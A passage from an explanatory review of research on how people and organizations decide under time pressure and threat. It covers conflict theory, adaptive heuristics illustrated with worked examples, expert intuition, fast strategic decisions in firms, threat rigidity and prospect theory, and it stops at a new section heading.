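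Kennedy's advisers were not calm either. In 1984, a high official from his administration told George that two important members of the group had been unable to cope, become passive and stopped doing their jobs. The others noticed and took over their work. This account comes from one person, more than 20 years after the crisis, but it suggests that a group can decide well even when some of its members cannot. Conflict theory describes individuals, and its criteria apply less neatly to a group in which one person's search can make up for another's passivity.

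### Nineteen crises and an argument about hindsight

If good procedures lead to good outcomes, governments that meet the seven criteria should do better in crises. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested this on 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. They searched written accounts of how the American president and his advisers reached their decisions for seven symptoms of defective decision making. The symptoms are roughly failures to meet the seven criteria, such as overlooking major options, searching poorly for information or making no contingency plans. They found that crises with more symptoms tended to damage American interests more and were more likely to increase international conflict.

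This evidence concerns process and outcome, and doesn't establish whether stress caused the defects. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) examined the sources of errors in the same 19 crises. It identified conditions such as leaders who were not impartial, a lack of methodical procedures and closed-mindedness in the group. These belong to groupthink, Janis's separate theory of how close-knit groups come to agree too easily, and most of them can be present in a group that is not under stress.

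*Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) challenged the 1987 study by re-examining its best documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. Welch argued that new evidence showed that the sources used for the coding were incomplete, and he questioned the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1989) rejected his criticism in the same issue of the journal.

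One disputed case out of 19 would not normally overturn a general result, but if historians had an incomplete picture of the best documented crisis, they probably had a less complete one of the others. The gaps in the record may also depend on how each crisis ended. After a disaster, journalists and official inquiries search for warnings that someone ignored. After a success, few people look for them, and participants have an incentive to describe their deliberations as wise.

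Suppose that every crisis involves four serious defects in the decision process, that these defects have no effect on the outcome, and that historians find 75% of them after a failure but only 25% after a success. Researchers who count the defects in the histories will find an average of three in the failures and one in the successes, and will wrongly conclude that bad process leads to bad outcomes. Having different people rate the process and the outcome would not solve the problem, because the bias is already in the histories. Researchers could reduce it by coding documents written before the outcome was known, as Holsti did with the messages of 1914.

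Difficult crises could also produce both poor procedures and poor outcomes. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, addressed this by studying 31 later decisions, from 1975 to 1993. They asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes and coded the decision process themselves from case studies. They also found that the way groups handled information was related to the outcome, and that features of the situation mattered very little. This makes it less likely that the difficulty of the crisis explains the link. It also fits poorly with conflict theory, because Janis and Mann expected a more threatening situation to have a large effect on how well groups handled information, and the study found only a small one. However, hindsight could have biased these case studies too.

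The link is also less clear outside government. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) examined 30 teams in organizations facing crises and found that symptoms of defective decision making did not significantly predict team performance. With only 30 teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Outcomes are also hard to rate because the rating depends on what they are compared with. People usually count the Cuban missile crisis as a success because it ended without a war. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, considers it a scandal that the two countries came so close to nuclear war over relatively minor gains. Kennedy's decisions look excellent compared with a war, but much less so compared with a settlement reached without risking one.

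### Measuring the patterns as habits

Mann and three colleagues also turned the patterns into a personality test, the 22-item Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, published in 1997. According to UBC Sauder's catalogue entry *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire*, it distinguishes four approaches to decisions: vigilance, hypervigilance, procrastination and buck-passing, which means leaving decisions to others. The questionnaire replaced a 31-item version that, according to UBC Sauder's *Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire (DMQ)*, also measured rationalization. A typical vigilance item in the older version is "I like to consider all of the alternatives."

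People describe how they usually decide on the questionnaire, so it measures a habit rather than a response to a particular crisis. Urieta, Aluja and colleagues (2021) gave it to 1,562 people along with a personality test. Scores on all three non-vigilant approaches were related to neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset easily. Such results help show who is prone to panic or delay, but like need-for-closure scores, they cannot show how a deadline affects decisions. People may also misjudge their habits. An anxious person, for example, may describe careful decisions as frantic.

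### Is a hurried search always a bad one?

The most direct experimental challenge to Janis and Mann came from Johnston, Driskell and Salas (1997), who compared vigilant and hypervigilant procedures on a naturalistic naval task. It resembled real work in which people have to act on incomplete information as a situation develops. In the vigilant procedure, people searched systematically, considered all the options and reviewed them before choosing. In the hypervigilant procedure, they looked at selected information, considered only a few options and chose quickly without a review. People who used the hypervigilant procedure performed better.

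This result makes sense if the situation changes faster than a person can complete a full search. By the time she has compared every option, some of her information is out of date and she has other problems to solve. A short search of the most useful information can then lead to more accurate decisions overall, even if it would be less accurate for a single problem with unlimited time.

But the experiment probably did not test the panic that Janis and Mann described. George quotes Janis's definition of hypervigilance, in which a person searches "in a panic-like state", jumps back and forth between options and impulsively seizes on a solution that promises relief. Someone who follows a quick procedure also searches only briefly, but she is not afraid and knows what to look at next. The head of the water company could use such a procedure if she spent her 20 minutes carrying out a rehearsed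 plan for a contaminated reservoir. To test panic, researchers would have to frighten people, let them search in their own way, and check that they believed time was running out.

Even so, Johnston and colleagues exposed a gap in conflict theory. In Janis and Mann's scheme, a person who hopes for a better option but does not expect to have time to find it can only panic. The scheme leaves out someone who sees that time is short, stays calm and deliberately searches less.

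## The case that people adapt well to short deadlines

The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson think people who are short of time usually respond by calmly looking at less information. In their view, everyone knows several ways of choosing, some quick and some thorough, and switches between them according to how much accuracy each gives for the effort. If they are right, a hurried person who ignores most of the information may be using her time well.

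In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), Payne, Bettman and Johnson supported this view with a computer simulation and two experiments. They published the work as a journal article in 1988 and developed the theory in their book *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993).

### Four ways to choose

Suppose a hospital manager is buying ventilators and has given three models scores out of ten. Higher scores are always better, so a cheap model scores well on price.

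| Model | Reliability | Ease of use | Price | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

She cares most about reliability, so she gives it a weight of 0.4. Ease of use gets 0.3, price 0.2 and servicing 0.1. Under the weighted additive rule, she multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

A: 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.2

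B: 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.2

C: 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8

She buys B, which is less reliable than A but much easier to use. This is a compensatory strategy, in which strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another.

She could also use a heuristic, a simple rule that uses only part of the available information. Under the equal-weight rule, which is still compensatory, she ignores the weights and adds the raw scores. The totals are 18, 28 and 27, so she again buys B. Under the lexicographic rule, she chooses the model that scores highest on the most important attribute and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. She then buys A, which has the lowest weighted total of the three.

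Under elimination by aspects, she sets a minimum score and goes through the attributes in order of importance, dropping any model that scores below it. With a minimum of 6, all three models pass on reliability, A fails on ease of use, and C fails on servicing, which leaves B. Like the lexicographic rule, elimination by aspects is not compensatory, so A's excellent reliability cannot make up for its low score on ease of use.

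Now suppose the ventilators are for remote clinics, where nobody can repair or replace one that breaks down. The manager gives reliability a weight of 0.7 and each other attribute 0.1. The weighted totals are 7.2 for A, 7.0 for B and 6.3 for C, so full weighing leads to A. The lexicographic rule also leads to A, but the equal-weight rule and elimination by aspects still lead to B. A shortcut that works for one problem can therefore fail on another with the same options.

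Time pressure gives the shortcut a further advantage. If the manager weighs B, then C, and runs out of time before she reaches A, she will buy B. The lexicographic rule would have led her to A, the better machine, after a glance at one column.

### Counting the mental steps

Payne and colleagues measured the effort each rule requires by counting its elementary information processes, which are small mental steps such as reading a score, comparing two numbers, adding, multiplying or dropping an option.

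Not counting the steps for moving from one item to the next, the manager needs 15 steps to weigh one ventilator: eight to read the weights and scores, four to multiply and three to add. Weighing all three models takes 45 steps, or 48 with comparing the totals and announcing a choice. The equal-weight rule takes 24 steps and the lexicographic rule 13. If she has time for only 32 steps, she can weigh and compare B and C, but not A. She could finish the lexicographic rule with 19 steps to spare.

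Payne and colleagues programmed a computer to apply ten decision rules to random problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. They varied how unequal the weights were and allowed the rules 50, 100, 150 or unlimited steps. Each of the 288 combinations of conditions had 200 problems. If a rule ran out of steps, the computer chose the best option so far if the rule tracked one, and otherwise picked at random from the remaining options.

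They measured accuracy by how much better each choice was than a random one:

relative accuracy = (value of chosen option − value of random choice) ÷ (value of best option − value of random choice)

With the manager's original weights, a random choice is worth 6.4 on average. Buying B therefore scores 1, buying C scores (6.8 − 6.4) ÷ (7.2 − 6.4) = 0.5, and buying A scores −1.5, which is worse than choosing at random. The table gives average scores for problems that could include a dominated option, one that another option matches or beats on every attribute.

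| Rule | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 steps | Unequal weights, no limit | Unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal-weight | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

With no limit on steps, the weighted additive rule scores 1.00 because its totals are the standard of accuracy. The best heuristics came close with much less work. The weighted additive rule took 160 steps on average, the equal-weight rule 85 and the lexicographic rule 60. With a limit of 50 steps, every heuristic in the table was far more accurate than the weighted additive rule, which was cut off before it finished.

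A mild limit did not have this effect. With 150 steps, full weighing was still the most accurate rule in all four kinds of problem, though its lead was small when the weights were unequal (0.91 against 0.90 for the lexicographic rule). A person with slightly too little time gains little accuracy from a shortcut, though it saves effort.

Payne and colleagues think that under severe time pressure it is most important to learn at least something about every option. In their simulation, the rules that left options unexamined lost the most accuracy. This makes Keinan's experiment with electric shocks more worrying, because his stressed students tended to choose before they had seen all the alternatives.

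However, the simulation somewhat understates how well full weighing can work under a deadline. Its weighted additive rule finished one option before starting the next, but people can also weigh all the options on one attribute at a time, starting with reliability and then ease of use. The manager would then have a running total for every ventilator when her time ran out. With the unequal weights, A would already be ahead after the first column. Some of the heuristics' advantage therefore comes from the order of the computer's calculations, and a person could get that advantage without giving up compensatory weighing.

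No heuristic did well on every kind of problem. When the weights were unequal and there were no dominated options, the equal-weight rule scored only 0.27, even with unlimited time. People can rely on heuristics only if they can tell which one suits the problem.

### What students did with 15 or 25 seconds

To find out whether people switch rules in this way, Payne and colleagues had 16 students at Duke University choose between sets of four gambles, with prizes of up to $9.99. The chances of the four outcomes were the same for every gamble in a set, so they served as the weights. The chances and prizes were hidden in boxes on a computer screen. Each box opened only while the student pointed at it with a mouse, so the computer could record what the students looked at, in what order and for how long. At the end, each student played one of the gambles they had chosen for real money.

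Each student made 40 choices, half with no time limit and half with a 15-second limit. Students in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds when nobody hurried them. In a second experiment, ten other students did the same task with a 25-second limit.

| Average per choice | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
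| Share of viewing time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 25 seconds, the students mainly worked faster. They also focused slightly more on the most likely outcome, a change Payne and colleagues call filtration, but this was not quite statistically significant. Their search order did not change. With 15 seconds, the students worked faster still, clearly filtered, and moved slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome before going on to the next, as people do when they use the lexicographic rule or elimination by aspects.

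Payne and colleagues concluded that people under time pressure first speed up, then filter information, and change strategy only when time is very short. This filtering fits Maule and Summers's view that hurried people keep the more important information, whether it is good or bad news.

The evidence is weaker for a change of strategy than for the other two. The shift in search order with 15 seconds narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), although another measure, of how unevenly students divided their time between the outcomes, was significant. Payne and colleagues also analysed the 640 choices in the first experiment largely as separate observations, though they came from only 16 people, which makes effects look more certain than they are. Since different students took part in the two experiments, nobody observed one person going through the whole sequence as the time limit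 shrank.

Time pressure reduced accuracy at first. In the first half of the 15-second experiment, students scored 0.63 without a limit and 0.33 with one. In the second half, they scored 0.61 without a limit and 0.63 with one. They had learned to cope after about ten hurried choices, which is encouraging for people who make the same kind of decision every day. A minister deciding whether to evacuate a city can't practise first, so the results from the first half are probably a better guide to how she will do.

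### Hurried players in games

Choosing is harder when the result also depends on someone else's choice. Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang (2018), in *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints*, tested the theory of Payne and colleagues in 29 such games. Under time pressure, players were more likely to choose without looking up any of the other player's payoffs. They used simple rules more often and less often chose the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

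One of the rules they used more often was "Level 1", in which a player treats the other's choice as random and picks the option that pays best on average. This can be a mistake. Suppose Top pays Anna 10 if Ben chooses Left and 2 if he chooses Right, while Bottom pays her 4 if he chooses Left and 5 if he chooses Right. Top pays 6 on average and Bottom 4.5, so a Level 1 player picks Top. But if Right always pays Ben more, he will choose it, and Anna will get 2. If she had looked at Ben's payoffs, she would have chosen Bottom and got 5.

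Even so, Spiliopoulos and colleagues found no significant loss of payoffs under time pressure. This may be partly because working out an equilibrium is less useful when the other player is relying on a rule of thumb. The finding does not rule out small losses, and in a game like Anna's, where the outcome depends on the other side's interests, ignoring those interests would greatly reduce her payoff.

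### Where adaptation fails

People have more trouble adapting when they have conflicting reasons to hurry and to be careful. *When time is money* (1996) reports experiments that imposed a cost for every moment of delay instead of a fixed deadline.

Suppose the prize shrinks by 2% of its original value every second. Someone who takes five seconds to find an option worth 90% as much as the best one keeps 81% of the best possible prize (0.9 × 0.9), while someone who takes 15 seconds to find the best option keeps only 70%. *When time is money* reports a simulation in which the lexicographic rule did very well under this kind of pressure.

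Participants in the experiments generally adapted to the cost of delay. But when delay was costly, they earned less if told to emphasize accuracy than if told to save effort, probably because people trying to be accurate kept searching after further searching cost more than it was worth. Telling people to be careful under time pressure can therefore leave them worse off, unless they also know what the delay costs.

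Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) also reduced people's payoffs the longer they took over risky choices. People decided faster, and having less time made mistakes more likely, as the speed-accuracy trade-off predicts. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij also show that a perfectly rational person can make more mistakes on the choices she spends longest on. One reason is that hard choices take longer and people get them wrong more often. Records in which quick decisions turned out better than slow ones are therefore poor evidence that speed helps.

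How well people adapt to short deadlines also depends on skill. Howard (2021), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of moves from online chess to compare what players gained by thinking longer about a move with what they lost by having less time for later ones. Skilled players seemed to balance the two well in both long and short games. Weak players spent too long on each move when they had little time. A simple intervention helped players allocate their time better, which suggests that people can learn to do this.

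Mental load can also prevent people from finding the right shortcut. In 2003 Bröder and Schiffer had people pick shares in a simulated stock market. Choosing by the single best piece of information that separated two companies earned slightly more than weighing everything. About 60% of participants used this simple rule when they could concentrate, but only 26% did when they also had to count how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits. If people took shortcuts to save effort, the distracted participants should have used the simple rule more. Bröder and Schiffer concluded that the distraction kept them from working out which rule earned more.

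People may also keep using a rule that has stopped working. In a later experiment, Bröder and Schiffer changed the payoffs after 80 choices so that a different rule worked best. Most people kept using their old rule, and a hint that something had changed barely helped. In an emergency, a team that has adapted very well to its normal work may likewise follow its usual routine when that routine fails.

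These results count against the idea that effort explains when people take shortcuts. If people can weigh several facts while counting nines, weighing cannot take much effort, and the hard part must be choosing how to decide. Pachur (2022) disagrees in part. He found that weighing can take considerable mental effort even when all the information is in view, and that this effort can make a simple rule the sensible choice. The stock market problems used at most three options and six facts, nearly all yes-or-no, so they may have been too easy to show the effort a larger problem requires.

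### Experts who consider one option

None of these experiments involved experts facing the kind of emergency they had trained for. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied such experts in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1986), interviewing 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. In about four in five of the 156 decisions examined, the commanders recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew from that what to do, rather than comparing two options as Klein had expected.

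Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. A commander who recognizes a type of fire also knows which signs to watch, what should happen next, what she can hope to achieve and what usually works. She imagines taking the usual action, then takes it if she foresees no problem or adjusts it if she foresees a small one. She considers another action only if she cannot make this one work, so she never has to compare two side by side.

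In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as it should have, and the living room was too hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed shortly afterwards. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but Klein's explanation is that the fire had not matched the pattern he expected.

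A commander who takes the first workable plan is "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first good enough option. Satisficing did badly in the simulation by Payne and colleagues, with a relative accuracy of about 0.3 at best, even without a time limit. But the simulated options came in random order, while an expert thinks of promising ones first. In 1995 Klein and three colleagues tested this by asking 16 chess players to think aloud about difficult positions. The first moves the players thought of were much better than chance.

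The interviews with fire commanders are weaker evidence that the decisions were good. The commanders described incidents from memory, and people can forget options they rejected in a second or two. Also, the lieutenant's story is famous because the floor fell in. If he had pulled his crew out of a sound building and let the house burn down, he would have had little reason to tell a psychologist about it.

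### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that people can develop trustworthy intuitions under two conditions: there must be stable links between the signs they can observe and what happens next, and they must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those links.

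Fire commanders largely meet both conditions. Fires follow physical laws, and a commander often sees within minutes whether the water is working. People who pick shares or make long-term political forecasts don't meet them, because the signs they rely on have little to do with the results. A regular environment can still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can learn from them because the odds are stable.

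Bad feedback can teach an expert something false. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

They also warn that people can feel sure of an intuition whether or not it is any good, so an expert's confidence is not a reason to trust her. Skill at one part of a job also does not necessarily extend to the rest. A surgeon may judge very well how to stop bleeding, where she sees at once whether she has succeeded, but judge much less well which patients will be glad of the operation in five years.

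Many high-stakes decisions give people little chance to learn from practice. A chief executive who decides on a large merger every five years makes six such decisions in 30 years, under different conditions each time, and may wait years to learn how each one turned out. She may be highly experienced and decisive, but she has had little chance to learn to recognize a good merger the way a commander recognizes a type of fire. If a deadline makes her rely on intuition, Klein's findings give no reason to expect her to do well.

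### Eight computer firms

Kathleen Eisenhardt's research suggests that companies can make even rare strategic decisions quickly without searching less. For *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), she studied eight microcomputer firms while the industry's technology and competition were changing rapidly. She interviewed their chief executives and other senior managers about how they had made major strategic decisions. The fast firms took less than four months, while the slowest took a year or more.

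The fast firms used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives. Their executives constantly followed current figures, such as orders and cash, so they had done much of their research before a decision came up. Executives at the slow firms relied more on forecasts and long-range plans. Fast firms also compared several alternatives at once, which made the weaknesses of each easier to see and gave them a fallback. Slow firms tended to pursue one option and look for another only when it failed.

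When executives in the fast firms could not agree, the chief executive and the manager most directly concerned decided, taking the others' views into account. In slow firms, disagreements could continue until an outside event forced a decision. The fast firms also performed better.

Even eight firms can provide some evidence if the pattern is perfect. Suppose four are fast and four are slow, and four of the eight follow a practice unrelated to speed. There are 70 ways to pick four firms out of eight, so the chance that the four following the practice are exactly the four fast ones is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%.

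But Eisenhardt was using the cases to build a theory and not to test one she already had. Someone who looks through many practices for those that separate the fast firms from the slow ones will find some by luck. If she considers 50 unrelated practices of this kind, the chance that at least one separates the firms perfectly is

1 − (69/70)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

Eisenhardt found several practices that fitted together, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation. But practices in a firm are rarely independent, and one capable chief executive could explain why a firm has good data, considers several alternatives, settles arguments quickly and earns high profits.

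Success could also make companies decide faster. A profitable company can afford better information systems and experienced advisers, and its managers may argue less because things are going well. Managers who know that a decision worked may also remember the process as more orderly than it was. Hindsight complicates the histories of international crises in the same way.

People also tend to end up in jobs that suit them. *Risk time pressure and selection effects* points out that people differ in how well they cope with time pressure, and that outside the laboratory they can choose work accordingly. Experiments that randomly assign deadlines may therefore exaggerate the harm to people who would choose a fast-moving job. Eisenhardt's fast firms may likewise have employed people who were good at deciding quickly, so a slow firm that copied their meetings might just make hasty decisions.

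Larger studies support parts of her account. In a 1991 study of 32 organizations in three industries, Judge and Miller found that organizations that considered more alternatives at once decided faster in every industry. Speed was associated with better performance only where conditions changed quickly. In 2003 Baum and Wally found, in a study of 318 chief executives, that faster strategic decisions predicted later growth and profit. Because performance was measured afterwards, it is less likely that success caused the speed, though good management could still have caused both.

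These studies measured how fast firms decided, but a firm can decide fast without being short of time. Three months may be all the time a well-prepared company wants for a strategic decision, so its executives may have been under no time pressure. Eisenhardt's findings are good evidence that a fast decision can be thorough, but they don't show whether her fast firms would still have compared several alternatives with a three-day deadline.

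## The case that organizations become rigid under threat

Eisenhardt's fast firms didn't drop alternatives, but they were successful and may not have felt in danger. In a 1981 article, the organizational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threats make individuals, groups and organizations rigid in much the same way. In this response, called threat rigidity, they process less information, leave control to fewer people and fall back on what they already know how to do.

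They used "threat" to mean something that endangers the vital interests of whoever faces it, such as the loss of a company's largest customer. A threat can last for years and may have no deadline, so their theory is not mainly about time pressure.

### From threat to routine

Suppose a chain of bookshops loses a fifth of its sales in a year. Its worried executives concentrate on the figures they know best, such as weekly sales per shop, and take over decisions about prices and stock that branch managers used to make. They now make more of the decisions with less information, and they repeat what worked in the last price war by cutting prices and ordering fewer titles. A branch manager who has noticed something new about her customers has less chance to act on it, and nobody at head office asks her about it.

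If the chain is losing customers to another bookshop with lower prices, price cuts may be the right response, and central control lets the chain make them quickly. If customers have started to buy books online, the price cuts lose money and don't solve the problem. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton drew the same distinction, according to *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Psych Safety's summary of their article. They thought rigidity could help when conditions had changed only a little, but made the threat worse when past experience no longer applied. They concluded that rigidity raises both an organization's chance of surviving and its chance of dying out.

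Many organizations prepare for familiar threats. *Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat* (1994) suggests that they keep sets of ready-made responses and use them in a predictable order. But they still have to recognize whether a threat is familiar, which is hard for an organization that has stopped taking in new information.

### Individuals, groups and organizations

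According to the theory, threatened individuals experience the narrowing of attention that Easterbrook described, and they also rely more on their existing beliefs and practised habits.

A puzzle that the psychologist Abraham Luchins used in the 1940s shows what relying on a practised habit means. A person has three jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and has to measure out 100 units. She fills the largest jar, then pours off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest twice:

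127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several more problems with the same solution, she gets jars of 23, 49 and 3 and has to measure out 20. The old method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much easier. In 1952 Emory Cowen found that people under stress were more likely to keep using the long method. Most of the 1981 article's evidence on individuals dates from around the same time.

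For groups, the prediction depends on where members think the threat comes from and whether they expect to overcome it. If they blame an outside cause and expect to win, the theory predicts that they will draw together, support their leader and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, it predicts that the group will become less united, dissent will appear and the leader will lose control. Robert Hamblin's 1958 experiments, in which he changed the rules of a game without telling the players, fit both predictions. Leaders gained influence in the crisis, but groups tended to replace a leader who had no solution.

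Staw, Sandelands and Dutton also offered a new explanation of groupthink. Every case on which Janis built that theory involved an outside threat, so the threat may have caused the bad decisions that he attributed to close-knit groups. In a simulation reported in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, groups that came to feel much more threatened got worse at solving problems, whether or not they had also become more united. But groups that were already united and became more so also got worse, regardless of any change in threat. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

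Organizations become rigid under threat for reasons that do not apply to individuals or small groups. A crisis produces more messages than people can read, as Holsti found in the records of 1914, so senior people rely on what they already know. Authority moves up the hierarchy, partly because the people at the top are responsible for the organization's survival. Managers also apply formal procedures more strictly and cut costs.

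An organization could therefore become rigid even if everyone in it stayed calm. So the similarity between the three levels is less informative than it looks, because one pattern may have several unrelated causes. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton warned that the studies they combined did not use "threat" and "control" in quite the same way, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

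### Tests of the theory

A team that is short of time will discuss less information whether or not it feels threatened. To separate the two effects, Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly varied threat and time pressure independently in a 1985 simulation in which teams ran imaginary companies. Threatened teams used less information, as the theory predicts, but they did not leave control to fewer people. One possible reason is that a team assembled for a game has no real hierarchy, so it has no leader to take control.

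In small-group experiments, Driskell and Salas (1991, *Group Decision Making Under Stress*) found that both leaders and ordinary members became more receptive to information from others under stress. This result is harder to fit into the theory, which predicts that members will defer to a leader but not that leaders will listen more to their members.

More recent experiments on individuals also raise doubts. In a doctoral thesis, Laycock found that threatened people did worse on a decision task and took longer to improve, but they were less likely than others to keep repeating a choice. They responded more to short-term rewards. Another of Laycock's experiments, in which the best option could change, found that threat increased people's learning rate, which is how far they revise an estimate after each result:

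new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

If someone expects 50 points from an option and gets none, a learning rate of 0.2 lowers her expectation to 40, and a rate of 0.6 lowers it to 20. A high rate helps if the option has become worse but harms if she was just unlucky. Threatened people in the first task may have done badly because they reacted too much to each result, which is closer to hypervigilance than to rigidity. But they were learning a new task, and the theory concerns people who have a well-practised response to fall back on, which a short experiment may not give them.

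Field studies avoid that problem because real companies have routines. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*, surveyed employees of a large high-technology company before, during and after it cut staff. They reported less creativity and less support for it during the cuts, and both recovered somewhat afterwards. This fits the theory and shows an effect that lasts for months. But people who have lost colleagues and fear for their own jobs may stop proposing ideas for that reason alone, even if their managers want to hear them.

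Researchers often cite the theory but have seldom tested it directly. Martins (2017), in *Threat Rigidity*, counted only a handful of direct tests, with mixed results overall. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of research and concluded that many studies that invoke the theory do not keep to its assumptions or central arguments. They ask researchers to establish which kinds of threat make organizations rigid, and under what conditions. The 1981 article gave part of the answer by predicting that groups would tighten control in some cases and loosen it in others. A study cannot test that prediction unless it measures whom the group blames and whether it expects to win, because otherwise either tighter or looser control would fit.

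### Why losses might make firms bolder

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests that a firm in trouble will take more risk. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and each additional euro gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losses also count about twice as much as gains of the same size.

In a simple version, a gain of €x million has a value of √x and a loss of €x million has a value of −2√x. Suppose a manager has to choose between losing €50 million for certain and a 50% chance of losing €100 million.

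Certain loss: −2√50 ≈ −14.1

Gamble: 0.5 × (−2√100) = −10

She prefers the gamble, although the average loss is the same, because the second €50 million of loss hurts less than the first. If the same sums were gains, the certain €50 million would be worth 7.1 and the gamble 5, so she would take the certain sum. Giving losses double weight does not change either choice.

Richard Cyert and James March reached a similar prediction by studying organizations. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they argued that managers set a target, or aspiration level, based on the firm's past results and those of comparable firms. If the firm falls short, they look for solutions until it meets the target. Later researchers applied this idea to risk-taking and change. On this view, the bookshop chain's bad year should make its executives look for new ideas, whereas Staw, Sandelands and Dutton expect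 them to stop looking.

The evidence is mixed. Henrich Greve found in 2003 that Japanese shipbuilders spent more on research when they fell below their targets. In 2006 he and Pino Audia studied factory expansion in the same industry and found that poor results made small firms less likely to expand, but not large ones.

Reviews that pool many studies find the same inconsistency. Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, combined 113 studies because their results often conflicted, and argue that differences in the firms' circumstances and in the action measured can explain much of the conflict. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback – Response Relationship*, pooled 263 results from 156 studies and also found that the response depends on the context and the outcome measured. The two reviews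 draw on much of the same research, so they don't independently confirm each other.

In *Unfinished business*, Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler (2023) reviewed 205 studies and found that executives' experience also influences how firms respond to poor results. They had expected executives with long experience in the job to respond less, because past successes would make one bad year seem less urgent.

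De Schryver thinks threat rigidity and prospect theory remain in dispute because most tests look at rare, risky actions and ignore the cautious things people in a struggling firm do every day. A company might buy a rival in a bad year, which a researcher would count as risk-taking, while each of its departments follows the rulebook more closely than before. The theories also predict different things. Threat rigidity concerns how much information people use and who decides, while prospect theory concerns risk, so a firm that rigidly keeps to its usual practices can still be taking an enormous risk.

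### Missing a target and fearing for survival

Some researchers try to reconcile the theories by looking at what managers pay attention to. They argue that managers take risks to reach a target when they compare results with it, but avoid anything that could make the firm fail when they fear that it will.

Suppose a firm's target is to avoid a loss this year. If it carries on as before, it will lose €4 million. It could instead launch a product that would leave it with either a €6 million profit or a €14 million loss, each equally likely. The average result is the same, but what is at stake depends on the firm's reserves.

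| Reserves | Carry on | Launch the product |
|---|---|---|
| €30 million | Survives, misses the target | Survives, 50% chance of meeting the target |
| €10 million | Survives, misses the target | 50% chance of meeting the target, 50% chance of bankruptcy |
| €3 million | Goes bankrupt | 50% chance of meeting the target, 50% chance of bankruptcy |

A manager who thinks only about the target launches the product in all three cases. One who thinks first about survival refuses when reserves are €10 million, but launches it when they are €3 million because she has nothing left to protect. This could explain the shipbuilders, since small firms usually have smaller reserves and a bad year is more likely to make their managers think about survival. But a manager who refuses the launch after studying it carefully is cautious, not rigid. To show rigidity, researchers would have to find that she didn't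 study it.

Threats also differ in whether they involve likely losses or reduced control. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, treated these as separate dimensions, linking reduced control to threat rigidity and likely losses to prospect theory. For example, a regulation that dictates how a firm must operate reduces its control even if it costs little, while a falling market brings losses but can leave managers free to choose their response. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected firms to respond to reduced control with cautious internal changes, and to likely losses with riskier external moves, such as entering new markets. Their predictions held for threats but not for opportunities. This suggests that both theories can be right about different threats, but many serious threats reduce control and bring losses at once.

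### A firm that fears being overtaken

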